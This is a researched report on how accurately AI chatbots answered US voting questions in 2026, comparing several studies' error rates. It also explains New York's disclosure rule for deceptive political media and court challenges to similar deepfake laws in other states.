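Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it makes a large difference. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports tests of six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Among answers that cited nothing, probably because the model hadn't searched, only about a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. People who monitored chatbots during California's June 2026 primary noticed something similar, according to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026). When the models searched, their answers included breaking news within hours. Without a search, some answers discussed a prominent candidate's 2020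 run for president but left out the current run for governor.

But searching can also cause errors, because the search engine may return last year's page, another county's page or a page that was wrong from the start, and the model bases its answer on those results.

### Five kinds of failure

Hallucinations, in the strict sense, are invented facts. In 2024, testers asked several chatbots where to vote in the ZIP code 19121, a majority-Black neighborhood in Philadelphia. Google's Gemini answered, "There is no voting precinct in the United States with the code 19121", PBS reported. This may be literally true, since precincts don't have ZIP codes, but a resident would have concluded that there was nowhere to vote.

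Search makes invented information less likely, but the model can still generate a sentence that none of the retrieved pages supports. In a study of Google's AI Overviews that The New York Times commissioned in early 2026, between 37% and 56% of answers had this problem, depending on the model, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). The study used general questions, and an unsupported answer can still be correct. Even so, the figures show that links under an answer do not prove that any of it came from the linked pages.

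Some chatbot errors about voting repeat rules that used to be correct. In ISD's test, five of the six models gave Arizona voters an old deadline for fixing a ballot signature that officials can't match. The models answered five business days after the election, but for 2026 the law allows five calendar days. The election was on 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday the 8th, and a voter who trusted the answer could have shown up two days late, on Tuesday the 10th. Other outdated answers would have done less harm. Minnesota used to require a registered Minnesota voter or a notary to witness an absentee ballot, but since 2024 any adult citizen can do it. A voter who followed the old rule might waste time looking for a notary but would still get to vote.

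It isn't always clear which failure has occurred. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026. The model probably reused the date from 2025, when Election Day was 4 November, though the date looks invented.

Chatbots often give facts from the wrong place because election pages resemble each other so closely. New York, Florida and Michigan each have a Monroe County, and all three counties publish similarly worded pages about registration, early voting and mail ballots. Search software that ranks pages by their similarity to the question can easily return the wrong county's page. A model may also default to what is most common in its training text, and Finn, Bell and colleagues found that generative AI tends to skew its election answers to the national level. Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, for The Washington Post, that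 Google's AI Mode placed a Maryland address east of Washington in the 5th Congressional District when it was in the 4th. The same answer included an outdated claim that Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

Some errors are falsehoods copied from a source, and in these cases the model has done roughly what its designers wanted. ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia. The Post traced the mistake to a page ChatGPT had cited on myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that anybody had cited it. He told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop", and corrected the page.

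The best-documented case of copying involves polls. On 20 October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the chatbot answers the group had collected since July quoted a Wedgewood poll, covering 15 of the 63 races it was following. None of the collected answers cited Wedgewood's own site. Most cited polling aggregators such as 270toWin, which had listed the polls next to real ones. A voter who checked the citation would have found the same number there, making the false figure look better supported. The New York Times had also included Wedgewood in its polling data.

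The last type of failure is omitting information or not answering. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on their ballots, but a ballot without it still counts if officials can verify the signature. When ISD asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. So the models could usually provide this information, but voters generally had to know to ask for it.

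A chatbot is sometimes right not to answer a question directly. When States United asked where the closest polling place was, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers, compared with 33.6% for all other questions. ChatGPT could not have learned from a web page where the user lived, so it was right to send the voter to the state's lookup tool.

### Why voting rules are a hard case

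The rules for returning a mail ballot differ by state, and drop-off places and hours differ by county. New York alone has 57 county boards of elections and a separate board for New York City. There may be only a few relevant pages for any one board's area and far more text about places where the rule is different, whereas millions of pages agree on a fact like the boiling point of water.

The rules also change between elections, and old pages stay online. New York's registration deadline used to fall 25 days before an election, until a law signed in December 2022 moved it to 10 days before. Somebody who asked a chatbot on 15 October 2026 and got the old rule would have thought the deadline had passed six days earlier, when nine days remained. The law that moved many local races to even-numbered years causes a similar problem, because most writing about those races puts them in odd years.

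Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, sees less excuse for the chatbots' errors. He told the Post that polling places, hours and candidates change more slowly than the subjects chatbots usually struggle with. Most voting facts are stable on most days, but when one changes, every earlier page that states it becomes wrong, and for a while the old pages outnumber the new one. Election offices add to the problem by leaving outdated pages and PDFs on their sites, which ISD advises them to remove.

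Many rules also come with conditions. Whether an Ohio voter who missed the deadline for changing an address can still vote depends on where they moved and where they go to vote. Seven of the 12 answers to that question in ISD's test were inaccurate or outdated, often because the model gave a definite instruction and left out the conditions. Other facts, such as poll sites, don't appear on any page because the state keeps them in a database behind a form, and a search engine's crawler can't type in a voter's address. Congressional districts raise the same difficulty, and several states redrew theirs between 2024 and 2026.

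ISD's results by state suggest that both outdated pages and weak models cause errors. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst models were only 23 points apart. That looks like a shortage of current pages, which would hurt any model. In Ohio the best model scored 83% and the worst 30%, and in North Carolina the best scored 87% and the worst 27%. The information must have been available in those two states, since at least one model found it, so the weaker models were probably failing to search for it or to handle the conditions.

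### Measured rates

In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration of journalists and researchers, asked experts to rate 130 answers from five models. The experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The organizers called the sample small and did not present it as representative. The test that James's office reported in November 2024 found frequent errors but gave no error rate. Its result supports a warning but can't serve as a baseline for measuring later progress.

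Chatbots have since become much better at answering simple questions. In September and October 2025, States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries how to register and when the primary and general elections would take place in six states. Google's answers contained a factual error 6.9% of the time (about 15 of 216 answers) and ChatGPT's 8.2% (about 23 of 281). In January and February 2026, the researchers collected 402 more answers about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, adding questions about voting by mail, polling places, candidates and the counting of results. They found no errors.

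This zero is slightly weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Around 2 February, in the middle of the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only links. At least 79 of the 402 answers consisted of nine words and a list, so they made no claims that could be wrong. Even if the other 323 were all written answers, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%. (When n independent answers contain no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n.) The second round also covered three states instead of six.

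The answers were also incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. Arizona, where at least nine people were running and more could still file, accounted for much of this. Across all the questions, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers. Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%, and its lists of links never did, although some of the links led to government pages.

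ISD asked harder questions about ten states, which it chose partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute. It wrote 15 questions for each state after consulting current and former election officials. In June 2026 it asked six models each question once, in English, with web search on. Of the 900 answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were accurate but incomplete in a way that could cause a voter to make a mistake, and about 12% were outdated or inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The models from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%.

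A project closer to the election found almost the same error rate with a different method. The advocacy group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to collect answers from seven AI products about 63 competitive races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated an outdated or inaccurate fact, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Answers that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step, made up 5.9%. The other errors, like the Minnesota answer about notaries, would presumably not have kept anyone from casting a valid ballot.

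Gardner, who founded the group, gives a total of 151,872 answers, but that covers the whole project, including questions about candidates and likely winners, so it is not the denominator of the 13.9%. Without the size of the October sample, nobody can calculate that figure's margin of error. The results were also interim, and the group planned a final report for November with its full methodology and data up to Election Day.

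Error rates differed widely between products. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the overall average implies a rate of about 7% for the other four. A voter's choice of chatbot would then affect accuracy more than most of the progress States United measured.

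For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan asked six popular chatbots to make voter guides, listing every race and candidate, for addresses in every county in the country. Of the more than 3,000 guides they analyzed, 48% didn't name the address's congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. Overall, about 41% of the guides named the right district and about 11% named the wrong one. Some coverage misreported the 48% as an error rate.

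Some of the guides listed contests that did not exist. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri, and Amazon's Alexa included one in New York for Chuck Schumer's seat, though neither state had a Senate race in 2026. For a Wyoming address, Claude listed what it could "confirm" about the Senate race, but the two people it named were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

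Chatbots give worse answers to voting questions in Spanish than in English. In ISD's test, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because of omissions. On whether a person could vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points below the English ones, though they were about as long. Dewey Digital asked four questions in Spanish about Arizona, Nevada and Texas, and the main problem was missing answers. For voting questions, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

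| Test | Period | Task | Systems | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News (AI Democracy Projects) | Early 2024 | Voters' questions, rated by experts | 5 models | 130 | About half inaccurate |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates, 6 states | Google AI, ChatGPT | 216 and 281 | 6.9% and 8.2% with an error |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Wider set of questions, 3 states | Google AI, ChatGPT | 402 | No errors, many incomplete |
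| de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | June 2026 | State voting rules, 10 states, English | 6 models | 900 | 12% outdated or inaccurate, 16% incomplete |
| Gardner (Dewey Digital) | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 7 products | Sample size not stated | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate, 5.9% able to mislead |
| Schaul and Duncan (Washington Post) | Published October 2026 | Voter guide for one address | 6 chatbots | Over 3,000 | 48% named no district, 22% of the rest named a wrong one |

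### Why the rates differ

Most of the variation in error rates comes from differences in the questions asked. "When is the general election?" has one answer for the whole country, while a voter guide for a rural address needs the district, the offices on the ballot and dozens of names. States United's second round and ISD's test were within five months of each other, and ChatGPT did well in both, so the gap between 0% and 12% is due more to the difficulty of the questions than to any decline in the chatbots.

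The length of an answer also matters, because most testers count an answer as wrong if any statement in it is wrong. Suppose each statement has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with n statements then contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five statements and 33% for forty. Long answers about politics will therefore look much worse than short ones about dates, even from the same model. This may partly explain why one figure from May 2026 is far above the others. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI, a company that has experts grade chatbots, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The company's overall failure rate of 90% also counts bias and poor choice of sources.

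Testers also differ in how they count non-answers. In the Post's analysis, ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Declining to answer lowers a chatbot's error rate, and a company can change how often its chatbot declines. In NewsGuard's tests, for example, leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web. Over the same year, NewsGuard reported, the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero.

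These tests may not show what a voter would see. ISD reached five of its six models through interfaces sold to software developers, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. It asked each question once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. Real users also have accounts, past conversations and follow-up questions. States United tried to measure the effect of browsing history by using a Google account with an interest in election skepticism, but Google switched to showing only links, which spoiled the comparison. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying how answers vary from user to user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they considered it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, published two weeks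 after the election, Bode and Groome (2026) still counted the technology's reliability among the fundamental open questions.

ISD and Dewey Digital used different questions, different states and partly different products, but they found similar rates of outdated or inaccurate answers, 12% and 13.9%. For questions that go beyond the date of the election, an error rate of about one in eight seems a fair estimate for 2026, with the best products well below it.

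### What the companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic both partner with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles election information and runs the voter service TurboVote. Anthropic told the Post that the arrangement brings "official, state-specific voting information directly into Claude.ai conversations", and that it had tested its models under pressure and strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and that ChatGPT shows its sources so people can judge them. Democracy Works argues in *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) that reliable answers depend on the data behind the tools. It supplies such data, so it has an interest in the argument, but ISD's results from Arizona are consistent with it.

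The partnerships did not prevent the errors the Post found. One reason may be that much of the help appears outside the chatbot's answer. ChatGPT and Claude add a link to a partner's website below many election-related replies, without changing the reply itself. A voter who has just read a confident answer of several hundred words may see no reason to click the link, and West told the Post that disclaimers have limited effect. State-specific data also isn't enough to determine which district an address is in. The partnerships may help more with ordinary questions about deadlines and identification. ISD cautions that its June data, gathered mostly outside the consumer apps, may not fully reflect the partnerships.

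Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors, and it paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. Google said its systems automatically compare generated claims with trusted data. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, did not reply. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT handled requests for voter guides after the Post contacted the company. The timing of these changes suggests that the companies had not run this fairly obvious test themselves, or had not acted on the results.

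### How many voters ask

Survey estimates of how many people take election questions to AI vary widely, mostly because the survey questions differ. In a June 2026 poll by Anchor Change and the Rainey Center, 9% of voters said they had at some point turned to AI for help understanding politics or deciding how to vote. A National Conference on Citizenship survey found that 2 in 5 Americans used AI to look up election information, according to the Post. Someone who used AI only to find the address of an early-voting site could count in the second figure but not the first.

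People may also use AI without thinking of it as AI, for example when they type a question into Google and read the first paragraph. States United cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of adults said they use chatbots, while 60% said they read the AI summaries above their search results.

The surveys and the error rates together give a rough idea of scale. Take 1,000 voters and suppose that each person who uses AI for election information asks one question about voting logistics. At 9% there are 90 askers, and at 2 in 5 there are 400. If 5.9% of the answers could mislead, as in Dewey Digital's October sample, then

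90 × 0.059 ≈ 5 misleading answers, and 400 × 0.059 ≈ 24.

At ISD's rate of 12%, the results would be about 11 and 48. At 0.9%, the highest rate consistent with States United's second round, they would be about 1 and 4.

This calculation applies one error rate to everybody, although the rate varies severalfold between products, and it assumes that voters ask roughly what the researchers asked. Many people who use AI for politics never ask about voting logistics, which would lower the numbers, but others ask several questions. If 5.9% of answers are misleading and errors are independent, a person who asks three questions has about a 17% chance of getting at least one answer that could mislead them. The calculation does not estimate how many votes are lost as a result.

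### Whether the advice still holds

The guide's case against relying on chatbots has become weak for the simplest questions. A voter who asked ChatGPT in early 2026 for the date of the general election would almost certainly have received the right one. Chatbots are also fairly good at correcting well-known falsehoods. ISD asked the six models it tested 300 leading questions in English, based on false or disputed claims about topics such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. The models rejected the claim 91% of the time and affirmed it 1% of the time. They did worse on vaguer claims that fact-checkers had covered less, but these results do not support a blanket rule against using chatbots for anything to do with elections.

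The remaining chatbot errors about voting logistics are most common where a rule has just changed or depends on the voter's circumstances, which is often why someone is asking. A voter who moved in September, or whose mail ballot came back with a signature problem, needs the exact rule and may have only a few days to act on it. Chatbots' average accuracy overstates how reliable they are for that voter, who can't tell from the answer alone whether it is correct. ISD found that models often gave definite answers to questions whose answers depended on the voter's circumstances, without warning that the rule had exceptions.

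Checking an official page takes so little time that voters would lose something by skipping chatbots only if they were nearly as accurate as the page. The best argument for using chatbots is that some people find official pages hard to understand, and a chatbot can explain a rule in plain words or in another language. Unfortunately, chatbots do worst when they answer in Spanish.

Greater accuracy may even make the remaining errors more dangerous. People check a tool less as they come to trust it, so a wrong answer from a chatbot that errs once in a hundred answers could mislead a larger share of the people who receive it than a wrong answer from one that errs once in ten. West already sees the habit of checking as weak, and said that people will believe something "because they Googled it, or a chatbot told them."

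The advice not to "rely" on chatbots was still sound in November 2026 if it means that voters shouldn't act on a chatbot's answer about voting logistics without confirming it. The evidence doesn't support telling voters never to ask a chatbot, and those who use search engines could hardly follow that advice. A chatbot can be a quick way to find the official page, provided the voter opens the page and checks that it is for the right county and year. Retiring the warning would require evidence from tests that put difficult questions about New York's own rules to the consumer apps in the last weeks before an election. Neither ISD nor States United included New York among its states.

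## New York's labelling rule for manipulated political media

The guide warns that a fake may reach voters without the disclosure label that New York law requires. The requirement is in subdivision 5 of section 14-106 of the state's Election Law, a section that also makes political committees put "paid for by" notices on their advertising. The subdivision does not ban manipulated media, so a campaign may publish a deepfake of its opponent if it carries the label.

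### What the rule covers

The label is compulsory for political communications that contain "materially deceptive media". In FindLaw's copy of the section, current to 1 January 2026, the term means any image, video, audio, text or other technological representation of speech or conduct that meets all three of these conditions:

1. It looks or sounds so authentic that a reasonable person could not tell it from reality.
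2. It depicts a scenario that did not occur, or that differs significantly from what occurred.
3. Somebody created or modified it with software, AI or other technological means.

The rule covers more than deepfakes. An image or video doesn't have to show a real person, so a realistic picture of an invented man stuffing a drop box qualifies. It doesn't have to involve AI either. The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi would probably meet all three conditions, since somebody used software to change how she spoke. The surveillance video from Atlanta would not, because nobody altered it, and the rule doesn't cover false captions on genuine videos.

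The first condition will probably cause the most argument because it depends on what a reasonable person would notice. The reaction to the Ossoff video showed that reasonable people can disagree about a single clip. The condition also makes the rule cover more material as the tools improve. A scene that may have been faked too clumsily in 2023 to need a label would need one if a 2026 generator produced it.

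Although the rule includes the word "text", it probably does not cover a chatbot that gives a wrong deadline. The duty to label applies only to someone who knows that the material is deceptive, and an answer to one user's question is hardly a political communication. The Legislature addressed chatbots in a separate bill, which would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several other state lawmakers. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it covered artistic and expressive content as well as factual answers, and might therefore conflict with federal free-speech protections.

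### Who must label, and how

The duty to label a political communication falls on any person, company, campaign, committee or other organization that distributes or publishes it with "actual knowledge" that it is materially deceptive. The duty therefore applies to people who knowingly pass on a fake as well as to its maker, but not to someone who shares one in good faith. Subdivision 5 doesn't define "political communication", which leaves some doubt about whether an ordinary voter's post counts.

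The label must read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated", using the word that fits the medium. On visual media it must be easy to read, in the same language as the communication and no smaller than the other text. The rule doesn't specify where on the screen the label appears or for how long, so a campaign can arguably put it in the last seconds of a video, after many viewers have scrolled on. The rule for audio is stricter. A speaker must read the sentence clearly at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the audio is longer than two minutes.

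There are four exemptions:

- Satire and parody need no label.
- News organizations may show the material in their coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question.
- Broadcasters and streaming services may run a paid ad without a label if they have their own consistent disclaimer rules and gave those rules to the buyer.
- Platforms, websites and publications are exempt for the initial dissemination of material that somebody else provided.

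Two further clauses defer to federal law. One preserves section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Under the other, nobody has to cancel, edit or label a communication where federal law forbids it. This matters for broadcasters, because federal law bars them from censoring candidates' own ads.

### What a court can do

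Only a candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the material can sue under subdivision 5, not voters, parties or election boards. The candidate can ask for an order stopping distribution, and for court costs and attorneys' fees, but not for damages. The case starts in the state supreme court, which in New York is a trial court, and goes ahead of other cases on the calendar.

The candidate must prove the use of materially deceptive media by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. Before an election, however, the court must grant preliminary relief if the candidate is more likely than not to win the case and a workable remedy is still possible. The provision on lawsuits also refers to people who "knew or should have known" that the material was deceptive, which is a looser standard than the actual knowledge required for the duty to label. A judge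 would have to reconcile the two, but actual knowledge is probably still necessary because a candidate can sue only over a violation.

Subdivision 5 sets no fine and gives the State Board of Elections no role. People can still complain to the board. Jay Jacobs, the chair of the state Democratic committee, did so on 10 August 2026 over AI-made ads by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, Newsday reported. Jacobs alleged that some of the ads lacked the label and that Blakeman was paying for them with public matching funds. A spokesperson for the board declined to comment. On 1 September, Blakeman posted another AI-made video of Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

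### From the 2024 budget to the 2026 proposals

Hochul and the Legislature added the rule to the Election Law through the 2024 state budget, though negotiators nearly dropped it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Election Deepfake Measure at Risk in NY Budget Negotiations* reported that Public Citizen, the Brooklyn NAACP and other groups had urged lawmakers to act and suggested a Senate bill as a possible alternative. That bill had a narrower definition and, like the final law, let only candidates sue. A second act, AGORA's *New York SB 9678 (Materially Deceptive Media in Political Communications)*, amended the labelling paragraph later in 2024 and added the clause about conflicts with federal law.

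In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed going further. Queens Daily Eagle's *Hochul wants to ban AI in political campaigns* described a plan to ban campaigns from using people's images without their consent in the 90 days before an election. She also wanted AI providers to tag their output with identifying data and large platforms to preserve the tags, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026). A third proposal, in a New York State Assembly budget document, concerned voter suppression and deception.

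The ban did not become law. The Legislature finished the budget on 27 May, and City & State's long summary, *Here’s what’s in the FY 27 New York state budget* (2026), lists none of these measures. In August, Newsday reported that New York still had no law banning AI in campaign ads.

Two Assembly bills also proposed a ban, one in addition to the label and the other in place of it. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law* (2026), introduced by Clyde Vanel in March, would keep the label and also forbid publishing materially deceptive media without the written consent of each person in it. The ban would start on the first day for collecting petition signatures, which fell in late February in 2026, so it would last much longer than Hochul's 90 days. The bill cleared a committee on 31 March, according to LegiPlex (2026), and would not take effect until January 2027 if enacted.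 New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (2026) followed on 29 July. It would drop the label and the knowledge requirement, ban the material outright, and add a fine of up to $10,000 per offense plus three times the amount spent making and promoting it. The bill reprints the existing paragraph as amended in 2024, so the rule had not changed by late July.

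New York also requires AI labels outside campaigns. Since June 2026, advertisements have had to identify AI-generated people as "synthetic performers", according to ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the election law* (2025), a bill by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would require provenance data in certain political communications.

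### A labelled attack ad

During a mayoral debate on 22 October 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted a two-minute video called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani", according to PoliticsNY's *Cuomo faces backlash* (2025). It showed Mamdani, who was running against Cuomo, walking through the city and eating rice with his hands. It then showed AI-generated "supporters", including a Black shoplifter in a keffiyeh, pimps, drug dealers and drunken drivers. The campaign quickly deleted the video. Its spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, called the video "a draft proposal that was neither finished nor approved", according to TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With ‘Racist’ Imagery*.

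Cole (2026) noted in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* that the video carried an AI label. If a reasonable person could have taken its scenes for real, the law required a specific sentence about manipulation, and a label with different wording would not have satisfied the rule as written. With that sentence, the ad would have been lawful under section 14-106. Most of the criticism was that the ad was racist and Islamophobic, which a disclosure label does not address.

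Cuomo had used AI to depict himself earlier that month. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an ad in which he trades on the stock exchange, operates a subway train and washes the windows of a skyscraper. Consent doesn't remove the duty to label, so a sufficiently realistic ad like this would need a label. In practice nobody could enforce the duty in court, because the only candidate with a right to sue would be the one who made the ad.

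### An unlabelled call with a false voting date

Suppose New Yorkers receive an automated call in which a convincing clone of someone's voice gives the wrong date for the election. The caller knows the person never said this but doesn't include a spoken label. If the call counts as a political communication, the caller has broken the law by leaving out the label.

When a call uses a cloned voice, only a candidate whose voice was cloned can sue under section 14-106. A governor running for reelection could sue, for example. Nobody could use this provision if the voice belonged to a county election commissioner who was not on the ballot, even though that voice might be more persuasive about a voting date. The attorney general could instead use the state's separate law against deceiving voters.

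The label is also a poor remedy for this kind of message. A call can open with "This audio has been manipulated", give the wrong date, and still comply with the rule, and some listeners will remember the wrong date anyway. A court order would probably come too late, since an automated system can make thousands of calls in an hour.

### An obvious parody

A parody that fools nobody needs no label because it does not meet the first condition and because the law exempts satire. However, some ads described as parody are hard to classify.

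In May 2026 Blakeman posted a cartoon in the style of *South Park* in which Hochul and Mamdani, with voices imitated by AI, face an angry town hall. Mamdani's character calls higher utility costs "actually a good thing because they encourage behavior change", a line a viewer could mistake for a real remark. The original post had no label, according to City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026). Blakeman's campaign said the video was satire and exempt, but then added a "Made with AI" tag to the post. The tag was not in the video and did not use the words the law requires.

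The law covers material that is "visually or audibly indistinguishable" from reality, so a realistic voice could be enough to bring the cartoon under it, even though no viewer would think the drawings were real people. The election lawyer Sarah Steiner told City & State that an average viewer could reasonably take the cartoon's audio for genuine. She argued that something is misleading, whatever its makers call it, if viewers have to be very discerning to tell it isn't real.

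By mid-July, Newsday had identified at least 17 videos from Blakeman that seemed to contain AI-generated material. Many had a disclosure at the end, but some had none. Blakeman compared them to late-night comedy in ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026), which also quoted a voter who thought they were meant "to trick people". A judge might well treat some of the videos differently from others, because one that shows Hochul and Mamdani as professional movers is plainly a joke, while one that shows a realistic Hochul explaining bail reform may not be.

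A Colorado case shows how an exemption similar to New York's can work, though the ruling has no authority in New York. State Senator Cathy Kipp complained about an AI-generated video that depicted her as a grocery cashier. In November 2026 a hearing officer dismissed the complaint, ruling that the video was parody and satire under Colorado's deepfake disclosure law, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). Two other deepfake complaints were still pending in Colorado.

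### An anonymous fake from abroad

A foreigner who posts a deepfake of a New York candidate has the same duty to label it as anyone else, but that duty is hard to enforce. The candidate has nobody to sue until someone identifies the person behind the account, and even then a New York court has little power over someone in another country.

The candidate can't easily turn to the platform either. The law exempts platforms for the initial dissemination of other people's material, and section 230 protects them further. New Yorkers who share the video believing it is real have no duty to label it. But if the candidate tells the owner of a prominent local account that the video is fake, and the owner keeps it up or reposts it, the owner may now have actual knowledge. A lawsuit might then stop that copy, but not the others.

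The labelling rule therefore works best against an identifiable campaign with a reputation and money to lose. It is of little use against forgers who hide their identity, and it does not apply to a real photograph with a misleading caption. Peter Loge of George Washington University, who studies ethics in political communication, told City & State that "the means of deception matters less than the deception itself".

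### The free-speech objection

A disclosure requirement is usually easier to defend than a ban because the speaker can still publish the message with an added sentence. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld required notices telling viewers who was behind an ad, reasoning that such notices don't prevent anyone from speaking. Disclosure rules still compel speech, though, and an intrusive enough label can ruin the message it accompanies.

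WSHU's *As Hochul posts AI images of herself* (2026) reported objections to Hochul's ban while it was before the Legislature. The legal scholar Nadine Strossen argued that offensive speech has constitutional protection whether a human voice or AI produces it, and that fraud, forgery and false impersonation are already crimes. Benji Federman, a county Republican chair, said AI helps poorly funded candidates make material that richer opponents pay consultants to produce.

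Courts have considered the constitutional objection most fully in California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Two months later Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day. According to the October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, he had roughly 360,000 followers on YouTube and 80,000 on X.

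California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive content in the 120 days before an election and sometimes for 60 days after it. AB 2839 also required labels on parody and allowed lawsuits against people who reposted prohibited material (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

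Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled for the challengers in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025 (Mendez, 2025). Because the law restricted speech based on its content, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. He accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, but wrote that they "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Mendez reasoned that California could have relied on fact-checking and counter-speech instead. He also found the law too vague, partly because the state could not say whether it covered Kohls's video.

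California argued that it only required disclosure. A spokesperson for Newsom defended "commonsense labeling requirements" as a way to protect elections, according to The Washington Stand, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025) filed a brief supporting the state. Mendez rejected this argument too. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers, quotes the objection that a compulsory label on a parody would "kill the joke". The lawyers also say that the required label was too large to fit on his videos.

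Mendez struck down the platform law for a different reason, holding that section 230 overrode it. California appealed in September 2025. The challengers defended the ruling on the platform law in their March 2026 answer, and the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supported them a week later.

No court has struck down Minnesota's law or settled whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent, shortly before an election, to influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case went on. The judge found that Kohls lacked standing to sue because the law probably didn't cover his labelled parodies, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.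 A federal appeals court left that refusal in place later in 2025. X, the social media company, filed its own suit against the law in April 2025.

In the most recent of these rulings, on 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred Montana officials from enforcing the state's law against the former legislator Dan Bartel and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) describes the law as a ban on using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position, while *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) says it requires disclosures. Both descriptions fit if the law bans such ads unless they carry a disclosure. The order protects only Bartel and the committee, but it suggests that allowing ads with a label may not protect a law from challenge.

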